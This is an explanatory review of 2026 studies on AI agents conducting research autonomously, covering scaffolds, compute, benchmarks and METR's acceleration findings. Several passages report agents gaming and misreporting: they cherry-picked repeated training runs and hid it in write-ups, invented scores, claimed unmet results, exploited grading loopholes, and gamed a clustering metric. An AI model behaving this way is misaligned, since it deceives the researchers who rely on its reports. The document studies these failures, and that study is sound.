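Claude Code's "Characterizing Operator Interaction Effects in Data Cleaning Pipelines" missed its closest predecessor. Preparing data takes a series of operations, such as filling in missing values and rescaling numbers, and the paper studies how they affect each other. Chang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ShapleyPipe*, had already proposed measuring how much each operation contributes at each position in the series. In an example from the current version of their paper, the same three operations give an accuracy of 0.743 in one order and 0.717 in another. Their method builds on the Shapley value, a game-theory formula that Claude Code also used in its two ShapleyPass papers on compilers.

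Claude Code neither cited ShapleyPipe nor compared its own work with it, so the paper can't show that the work adds anything. The PR reviewers still gave the paper an average score of 5.33, tied for second highest. A faster computer would not have helped, because the agent had not identified the comparison it needed.

### Would more compute help?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute is not the bottleneck. They tested this by having Codex repeat the eight GPU seeds on Nvidia H100s, which are much faster than the A6000 and have 80 GB of memory. The 24 new papers averaged 4.26 under PR, compared with 4.50 for the original 24.

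Zhang and colleagues say on their project page that this difference is not significant. The averages for the eight fields suggest a standard error of about 0.16, so a true gain of more than about 0.1 points is unlikely. This is reasonable evidence that H100s did little to improve Codex's scores.

The results for individual fields are less reliable. The comparison table gives Codex's original average in privacy as 4.00, but Codex's three privacy papers scored 5.33, 4.00 and 4.67, which average 4.67. Averages recalculated from the individual papers are lower in the H100 run than in the original in six of the eight fields, but the published table shows a fall in only four. The table's overall averages are correct.

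It is also unclear how much extra compute Codex had. Zhang and colleagues mention one H100 when describing the setup and eight when reporting the results. They say the budget was "matched to the A6000 runs" but don't define it. If they matched the time limit, eight H100s would have given Codex more than eight times the computing power. If they matched total GPU-hours, Codex's only advantage would have been faster chips, since a project that took eight hours on one A6000 would have had only one hour on eight H100s. According to the project page, all other settings were identical, which suggests the same time limit but leaves the number of GPUs unclear.

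In either case, the agent decides how much of the hardware to use. Codex's original plans were short, and the study doesn't report whether they grew on the H100s or whether fewer of the new papers were underpowered. If Codex ran the same small experiments faster, its scores would stay flat even if larger experiments would raise them. Unused resources are a recurring problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. A more direct test would give an agent a fixed, larger plan and change only the hardware.

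Codex was also the agent least likely to benefit from more compute, since its experiments were underpowered about as often on CPU seeds as on GPU seeds. Claude Code's rate of underpowered experiments rose from 13% on CPU seeds to 33% on GPU seeds, and it spent far longer on its projects than Codex did. Hardware may have limited Claude Code, but nobody has tested this by repeating its papers on H100s.

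### Would a better scaffold help?

One way to improve a scaffold is to check the evidence before the agent can build on it. *AutoResearch: Insight In, Hallucination Out* (Infinite Evolution Lab at EvoMap, 2026) describes a system that does this. (This AutoResearch is not Karpathy's program.) After an experiment, one agent checks whether the code and procedure still fit the original hypothesis, and another judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The second agent sees the hypothesis, the plan, the files and the criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work, so it is less likely to adopt that agent's mistaken assumptions.

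The verdict is PASS, PARTIAL or FAIL, and anything other than PASS sends the work back for diagnosis, revision or another run. The rule for accepting a claim c is:

Accept(c) ⇒ V(c, E, Γ) = PASS

E is the evidence for the claim, Γ is the set of criteria, and V is the reviewing agent's verdict. Each item of evidence must include an action, its output and a saved record such as a log. Kimi Code's DU-VPT could meet this requirement even though its scores were invented, so the reviewing agent would still have to read the code.

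In one test, the system had to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices accurately in under 200 milliseconds, with run-to-run variation below 20%. The first attempt was fast and accurate but too variable. The system traced the variation to a timing error. It had added up the processor time used by several cores instead of measuring elapsed time. After correcting the error, it reported a time of 3.4 milliseconds. The check worked well because the criteria were exact and set in advance. It is harder to write such criteria for whether an experiment uses enough datasets.

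EvoMap then compared five systems on this task and on a search task that matches aerial images with captions. The audit counted "confirmed issue events" in each system's files.

| Task | AutoResearch | R&D-Agent | AutoResearchClaw | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | 5 | 11 | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Matrix multiplication | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

These counts are weak evidence. EvoMap developed the winning system. It doesn't define an issue event or say who did the audit or how serious the issues were. A system that does less work has fewer chances to make errors. On matrix multiplication, the winning system had only one fewer issue than the next-best systems. All five systems had the same objective and rules, but EvoMap doesn't say that they used the same language model, so the scaffold may not explain the differences. The image-search experiment also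 used only one dataset, a limitation that counted against many of the 117 papers.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which every scaffold had the same language model and the same time limit per experiment. Across 25 machine learning topics, the paper's own scaffold, running without human help, scored 0.596 out of 1 for its experiments and analysis, compared with 0.511 for AIDE-ML and 0.419 for the AI Scientist-v2. The developers of the winning scaffold also designed the benchmark, and AI judges did the scoring, but the result suggests that scaffolds matter even when the model stays the same.

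They also removed one component at a time on ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. Without the component that repairs failed experiments, the system completed papers on six topics instead of ten. Without debates between agents about the hypotheses and results, average quality fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10. Without the check on numbers, five papers instead of three reached the passing score of 5, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had recorded.

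Checking that a paper's numbers are real doesn't show whether the experiment answers its question. In one project, the system compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data and found zero bias in all eight. The paper passed the check because the zeros were real measurements, even though they made the comparison meaningless.

Human guidance made a much larger difference. In single attempts, the papers averaged 4.03 without human help and 7.27 when people stepped in at six important points. When people gave guidance only before the experiments, the average was 4.28, even though they made useful corrections such as cutting an experiment from 240 conditions to a feasible 60. When they gave it only after the experiments, the average was 5.08. Each average covers only six to eight papers, but the results suggest that a better plan isn't enough if nobody checks how the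 agent carries it out.

Checking whether the agent follows its plan may matter more than checking its numbers. *Beyond Execution* (2026) tested a scaffold for reproducing experiments, which scored 44.2 on average. Removing the number check lowered the score by 0.7 points, while removing the check on the experimental procedure lowered it by 5.5. Without the procedure check, the scaffold couldn't detect when an agent had quietly changed the dataset or the evaluation to get around hardware limits. Limited compute can therefore make an agent depart from its plan, even if adding more doesn't lead it to plan better experiments.

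Fei and colleagues are more doubtful that the scaffold is to blame. They examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and scaffold, and found the same kinds of failure in all eight. In particular, agents did not check their conclusions against their findings or question their approach. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the models, but their design can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because each model ran in only one scaffold (six in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI). All three scaffolds are general-purpose coding agents. Fei and colleagues did not test whether a scaffold built to force such checks would prevent these failures, and they leave that question open.

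## Do other tests of end-to-end research find the same gap?

Most other tests from 2026 find the same gap, even with newer models, bigger budgets and expert judges. Agents can do most of the programming in a research project by themselves, but they often rely on weak evidence and stick with failed approaches. The clearest exception is ScientistTwo, a system from Google that improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine learning problems. It started with those methods, their data and their measures of success, so it didn't have to find its own question.

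### Open questions judged by experts

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that human researchers had already answered, but whose answers weren't yet published, and asked those researchers to grade the agents' work. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether changes to a language model's weights can control each of its personality traits separately. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect this but stay silent when the data changed and the accuracy didn't.

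For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for GPUs. The original authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper 1 (strong reject).

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, including GPU machines that kept crashing. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents were fairly honest. Their helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

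The reasoning failed once the first ideas didn't work. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after small tests on data it had artificially altered. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a new approach, it concluded that signals from inside the model were no help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all signals fail. The agent did propose an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

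The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It tested one of its three candidate methods, saw some positive results and ignored the other two.

More criticism didn't help the agents. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer had listed the most serious flaws, such as hand-picked data, alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents also had access to SAR, the most lenient of their reviewing tools, and cited its favourable verdicts in their final reports. Recognising which flaws required starting over was therefore a bigger problem than detecting them.

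Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also solved the same problems their own way and co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, some of the failures aren't a matter of opinion. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

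### Was the scaffold too loose?

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from *Nature*, reports that some experts think the scaffold had too few guardrails and that a stricter one would solve part of the problem.

There is some evidence that the scaffold contributed to failed runs. It was supposed to keep the agent from writing its paper during the first 48 hours, but a helper agent could lift the restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each restart erased part of the agent's working memory. Two thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought scaffold limitations might explain a failed run.

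To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little money left when it began to scale up a solution. The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's bug caused the failure. But it doesn't answer the critics, because Codex is another general-purpose scaffold, not a stricter one.

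A stricter scaffold could enforce page limits and exploration time, but whether it could make an agent choose convincing data is less clear. The team had already asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs, and Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, much the same mistake the research agents made. According to Huxiu, the team is still improving and testing the scaffold.

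### At which stages do agents fail?

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored every stage of a project separately, because a rejected paper doesn't show where the project went wrong. Its main task comes from a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings, which is difficult because the electrodes pick up different neurons from one session to the next. Agents got the problem, the core idea, the data, one GPU and 72 hours. They had to establish ten claims, such as that the new decoder beats every baseline on all three subjects, and each claim had a criterion fixed in advance.

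Nine combinations of model and scaffold did the task twice, and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded every run against the published paper. The average score was 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning, 42.2 for the experiments, and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Each stage has its own criteria, so part of this difference could come from stricter grading of the experiments. The number of claims the agents established is easier to interpret. In the first set of runs, Opus 5 found that 14 of 90 claims met their criteria, and GPT-6 Astra found 5. In the second set, they found 16 and 9. For a second published paper, 25 of 88 claims met their criteria.

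The breakdown of the experiment score explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and the good engineering in the shadow evaluation. Agents scored 56.8 for implementing the method, 41.8 for running everything they needed to run, and 26.8 for the quality of the results. They could often build the program, but its output didn't support the claim.

Weak plans partly explain the weak experiments, even though the plans scored higher than the experiments. When Jiang and colleagues had three agents start each stage from the published paper's version of the earlier stages instead of their own, the agents' experiment scores rose by 19 to 31 points.

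The agents' reports of their progress were unreliable. In their first runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight of the ten claims, but Opus 5 confirmed only three of Sol's and four of Astra's. More attempts rarely helped. GPT-5.6 Sol tried six times to improve its decoder for one subject and raised the share of variation it explained from 0.49 to 0.54, which still didn't meet the criterion. Four of the nine first runs lasted less than an hour, although 72 hours were available.

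Newer models did better in the same scaffold, Codex. The overall score rose from 45.0 with GPT-5.5 to 63.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.6 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the two judges, so its score may be slightly too high. Specialised scaffolds did not help. With GPT-5.5, Codex alone scored higher than two versions with added research skills (43.0 and 39.2) and two dedicated research systems, DeepScientist (37.3) and AutoResearchClaw (21.4). AutoResearchClaw had beaten other scaffolds in its developers' own tests, so an advantage on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Here it broke down twice, once because of missing software and once because it misidentified the dataset.

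These findings rest on only two research papers, which the models may have seen in training. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that grading against a published paper can also undervalue a good alternative approach.

AutoResearchEval, the collection of 800 runs by Fei and colleagues, is much broader, with 100 tasks drawn from published papers in seven sciences. Each task gives the agent what was known before the paper and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's method or result. Seventy of the tasks have no target number to measure the agent's progress against. After each run, an AI judge reads the code, logs, data and report, and labels each failure.

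Fei and colleagues identified 45 kinds of failure, spread over all six stages from ideation to the final self-review. Some cross several stages, as when later work builds on an early error or the project drifts from its goal. They therefore blame the agents' general failure to question their own work rather than a single weak stage. The shadow evaluation also showed this failure.

The judge agreed well with human experts on 50 runs, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model that saw only a transcript reached only 0.53. However, the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine their list of failures, so agreement on new runs could be lower. The study also has no human projects for comparison, and a judge that checks for 45 kinds of failure would surely find some in those too.

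### Is it a failure to differ from human researchers?

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human researchers by measuring how closely their decisions match. It uses a framework called AutoHRS and 152 papers that ICLR 2026 had selected for talks. For each paper, an agent did three separate tasks, for a total of 456 runs: it proposed an idea from the paper's references and general direction, planned experiments for the human authors' idea, and wrote a paper from their findings. The agents ran no experiments, so the study tests research decisions rather than complete projects.

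For each task, a checklist covers the choices in the human paper, such as a particular baseline. The agent's work gets 1 for each item it contains, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The final score is a weighted average:

S = Σ w_d × S_d

S_d is the average score in one category, such as the research problem or the method, and w_d is that category's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. On average, the best idea for each paper scored 0.29, the experiment plan 0.36 and the written paper 0.65. The average for all ideas was 0.15.

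Low scores like these don't by themselves show failure, because two human teams with the same references would probably propose different methods, and both could be good. Si and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a second human team, so it's unclear what score a competent researcher would get. Scores may also rise from stage to stage because the later tasks leave less choice. Many methods can address the same problem, but a paper about a given set of results has to report those results.

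Similarity doesn't guarantee success either. In the shadow evaluation, the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, who nevertheless rejected both papers.

How the agent and the humans differed is more informative than the score. When Si and colleagues read 20 of the agent's ideas, they found that 17 mainly combined elements from the reference papers, while the corresponding human ideas did not. GPT-6 Astra found this pattern in 78.4% of all the agent's ideas. The agent's experiment plans also tended to use common models and standard measures rather than ones suited to the question. This weakness is plausible and resembles the outdated baselines in the 117 papers. But current models may be more original, since the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that the researchers chose because its training data ended before the ICLR papers appeared.

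Directly judging an idea's quality avoids the problem of similarity. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals in political science with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. If this also holds in computer science, an agent given only the name of a field has to start with the hardest part of research, choosing a question.

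### Can agents find better methods?

Performance is easier to judge than an idea, since a new method can be tested against an old one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI that measures performance in this way. Without internet access, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique that improves a language model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the SDPO paper.

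Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from existing methods.

Both agents had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best one. Suppose a useless method scores the same as the baseline on average, but individual runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average, so reporting only that run makes the method look like an improvement. Reporting the average of all ten would avoid this bias.

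The agents' logs show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol honestly reported a negative result in the rerun of the shadow evaluation. It may have behaved differently on InnovationEval because that test gave it a specific score to raise, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

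InnovationEval has covered only one invention so far. It also sets a demanding standard, because the evaluators chose a human project they knew had succeeded, and many human projects fail. A lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still couldn't match it, so making a known idea work was also difficult.

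*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results. Its system uses Claude Opus 4.8, the model from the shadow evaluation, together with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The system worked on 107 problems from papers accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), people supplied the problems, datasets and metrics. The system also had the papers' code.

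ScientistTwo looks for limitations in the published method and proposes ideas to overcome them. It tests each idea on part of the data, drops those that do badly, and runs the promising ones in full. In later rounds it develops new ideas from the results so far, but also tries some of its untested original ideas. This forces it to move on from a failed approach, which the agents in the shadow evaluation rarely did. It then runs ablations and writes the paper. A run takes two to three days and costs about $3,765, not much more than the model budget in the shadow evaluation.

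The system beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. Its median gain on these 86 was 7.7% and its mean gain was 25.2%, so a few very large gains pull up the mean. If the 21 failures are counted as zero gain, the mean falls to about 20%.

Percentages like these also depend on the measure. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is a 50% improvement, but the same change measured as accuracy, from 98% to 99%, is an improvement of about 1%. In one of the paper's main examples, a method for forecasting time series, the average error fell by 2.5% on one measure and by 0.2% on another.

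Selection may inflate the gains here too. ScientistTwo picks its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, then reports those same results in the paper. When a system tries many ideas, the best score is partly due to luck. Nam and colleagues don't estimate this effect, which matters most for small gains. In an audit of 49 papers, rerunning the code reproduced all the reported scores. This is good evidence that the numbers weren't invented, but it doesn't show that the gains would hold on new data.

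A system can also raise a score without making a scientific advance. On four of the ICLR problems, AutoSOTA had a median gain of 5.0%, compared with 2.2% for ScientistTwo. But Nam and colleagues report that AutoSOTA introduced no new algorithm on the ICLR papers and changed at most a few lines of settings in each.

ScientistTwo and InnovationEval can both be right because they tested different tasks. ScientistTwo started from a published method, and any improvement counted as a success. The agents in InnovationEval started from an older baseline and had to make an advance as large as SDPO by themselves. Current agents seem to be good at improving a known method when they have a clear measure of success, and much worse at finding a substantial new one.

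### Are ScientistTwo's papers as good as human ones?

Nam and colleagues also report that ScientistTwo's papers score higher than accepted human papers with two AI reviewers, SAR and ScholarPeer. The table compares the human papers that supplied the problems with the papers ScientistTwo wrote on those same problems. The human averages in the last row are calculated from the three rows above.

| Source of the problems | ScholarPeer, human papers | ScholarPeer, ScientistTwo | SAR, human papers | SAR, ScientistTwo |
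|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| All | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

ScientistTwo has a clear lead only when ScholarPeer does the scoring, and it also uses ScholarPeer to revise its drafts. It keeps running extra experiments and rewriting until ScholarPeer gives the paper an 8 or it reaches the limit on rounds. On the ICML problems, two rounds raised the ScholarPeer score from 5.2 to 7.6, but the SAR score only from 5.6 to 5.7. Most of the rise therefore seems specific to ScholarPeer's scoring.

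SAR played no part in the revisions, and it gives the human papers a slightly higher average score. Their lead is clear among the ICML spotlights, which are some of the conference's most highly rated papers. SAR is also a weak judge that has overrated AI-written papers before, and its scores don't follow measured performance. On one problem, ScientistTwo improved on the human method and then improved its own method twice. Performance rose each time, while SAR's rating went from 6.5 to 5.6 to 7.1.

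The human reviews are better evidence. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of the papers with accepted human papers, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means equally good. The papers averaged 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. These scores are much better than the results of the shadow evaluation, but the 33 papers cover only problems on which the system had succeeded, and Nam and colleagues don't describe the comparison as blind. Unlike the graders in the shadow evaluation, the reviewers had not necessarily worked on the same question themselves.

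ScientistTwo also shows that automatic checks can remove many of the kinds of error found in the 117 papers. In 11 of 49 papers, the method described didn't match the code. After an agent compared the two and the mismatches were corrected, the audit found none. Searching for each of about 1,800 references also led to the removal of all 19 that didn't exist. The corrections target the same errors as the audit, so the perfect result is probably weak evidence about other kinds of error.

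### Where the tests agree

Claude Opus 4.8 received scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 in the shadow evaluation, while the papers it helped write for ScientistTwo were on a par with accepted human papers, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The two tests also differ in how open the question was, how strictly the scaffold controlled the work, and who judged it. No study has varied these factors one at a time. The table also covers the ResearchArena papers of Zhang and colleagues and *Into the Unknown*.

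| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do most of the programming | Shadow evaluation, ScientistTwo | Some systems in ResearchFlow-Eval broke down. In InnovationEval, models that probably knew SDPO couldn't match it. |
| Their experiments are often too weak for their claims | ResearchArena, shadow evaluation, ResearchFlow-Eval | Human reviewers rated ScientistTwo's experiments slightly above those in human papers. |
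| They rarely question a failing approach | Shadow evaluation, AutoResearchEval | ScientistTwo's scaffold makes it drop weak ideas. |
| Their reports are unreliable | ResearchArena, *Into the Unknown*, InnovationEval, ResearchFlow-Eval | The shadow evaluation found no significant misreporting in the final papers. ScientistTwo passed its audit after corrections. |
| They can beat published human methods | ScientistTwo, with the problem, data and measure supplied | InnovationEval's agents reached at most 15% of a human technique's gain. |
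| Their ideas differ from those of human researchers | AutoHRS, with an older model | In the shadow evaluation, their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. |
| A specialised scaffold improves the research | ScientistTwo's results suggest it, but without a test of the same models in a simple scaffold | In ResearchFlow-Eval, none of four specialised systems scored higher than Codex alone. |

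## How does the result fit with AI that solves open problems and speeds up AI research?

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and sped up work at the companies that build them. That year, agents given only the name of a field also wrote 117 papers that fell short of the standard of a leading conference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because success is checked differently in each task. A proof can be tested for validity, and a new recommendation system can be scored against the old one. Writing a research paper involves choosing the question, planning how to gather evidence and deciding when there is enough, and no program can confirm that those choices are right.

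The difference doesn't explain everything. Agents also fail at some tasks with a fixed score, and they are improving at some tasks without one.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

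That rate is useful in mathematics because a program can often weed out the failures. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a formal language in which an author spells out every step of a proof, and its checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In December, another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and GeekRadar reports that the main result is proved in Lean.

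Some results are easy to check even without Lean. In 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

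Experimental research has no equivalent of Lean. A program can compare a number in a table with the log, but it can't show that one small dataset is enough to support a general claim. Lean can't show whether a theorem was worth proving either, and here the prompts supplied the problems. In September, 25 Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called this a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

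### Experiments with a fixed score

Experiments can come close to this situation if people choose the problem and the score in advance. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). They asked how well a strong model can learn from the imperfect answers of a weaker one, and measured this as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

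A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days with existing methods. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that wrote Claude Code's papers in ResearchArena, then reached 0.97 in about 800 combined hours. However, their best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a larger model in its own training system. Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem, such as by running code to check whether it was correct instead of learning from the weak teacher.

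Amazon used a similar loop on a commercial system. Its paper *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks, based on Karpathy's autoresearch. The agents worked on two parts of Amazon's book recommendations. In the first, the system picked the six books most similar to each book a customer had bought, and the score, Recall@6, was how often those six included the customer's next purchase.

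| Who did the work | Best Recall@6 | Compared with human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, over four engineer-weeks | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| One agent, changing only settings and model design | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| One agent, rewriting the whole training program | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| The same, plus an agent that repairs code before it runs | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| The same, plus an agent that suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% | 1.82× |

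The 6.90% comes from the most favourable of 11 test dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline, which is still a large gain. The table lists the set-ups in chronological order, and the later ones also built on earlier discoveries, so the added agents may account for less of the gain than they appear to. The figures also don't show whether customers bought more books, since the first live trials were still under way.

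The agent that wrote the experiments ran on Sonnet 4.6, and the two helpers ran on Opus 4.6. Models of the same generation as those in ResearchArena could therefore improve a real product within a well-defined loop. But the main agent needed help. After it had spent five rounds making small changes to the same compressed data, the third agent pointed out that the problem was the input, not the model. The main agent then built a richer description of which books people buy together, and Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three rounds.

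In the second part of the project, the score was incomplete. An agent had to sort books into groups and subgroups, and the score measured only how similar the books within each group were. The agent found that it could raise the score by making more and smaller groups, until many of the deepest groups held a single book and were useless for browsing. The engineers restricted this and added other criteria, but none of the 15 runs met all three usability criteria at once.

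Chandran and colleagues concluded that the criteria conflicted and that tuning could not satisfy them all. If so, the agent could not have met its targets, but it failed to question them. A person had to recognise the conflict and solve the problem outside the model. The agent also had trouble remembering what it had learned. It tested a training length of 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions already listed this as a failure.

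### What METR measured

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published two widely discussed findings in November 2026. One concerns a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers.

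METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

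Horizons look much shorter in everyday work. OpenAI examined its own researchers' use of agents in a November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If success falls as tasks get longer, the agents' horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, must be below four hours.

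*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the figures at a stricter threshold, 80% success. METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam derived the estimates from the models' general benchmark scores. They also depend heavily on the threshold, because if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees set were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on them, however short they were. But the difference is large even at 50%, with 27 hours compared to less than four.

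METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

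The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three measures of AI capability, which, like the time horizons, mainly cover work with clear answers. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warned that AI may not have improved as quickly at tasks whose answers are harder to verify. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check for success. Easy checking therefore helps both when a company trains the model and when the model discards its failed attempts at a problem.

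### Why AI can speed up research without completing it

A project that agents can't finish alone may still go faster with their help, because people can do the parts at which agents fail. The time that those parts take then limits the overall gain. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole project becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of its original time, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about faster coding at Anthropic, though he gives it as his personal opinion and some colleagues reject it.

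The limit is not fixed, since agents may take over more of the other work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

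Agents can also save time when they fail more often than they succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time at a task that takes a researcher three hours, and checking its result takes half an hour. A researcher who tries the agent first, and does the task by hand only when it fails, spends about 2.1 hours on average (0.5 + 0.54 × 3) instead of three. This works only if the researcher can recognise a failure. An agent working alone often carries its mistakes into the next stage. If a project has ten steps and the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

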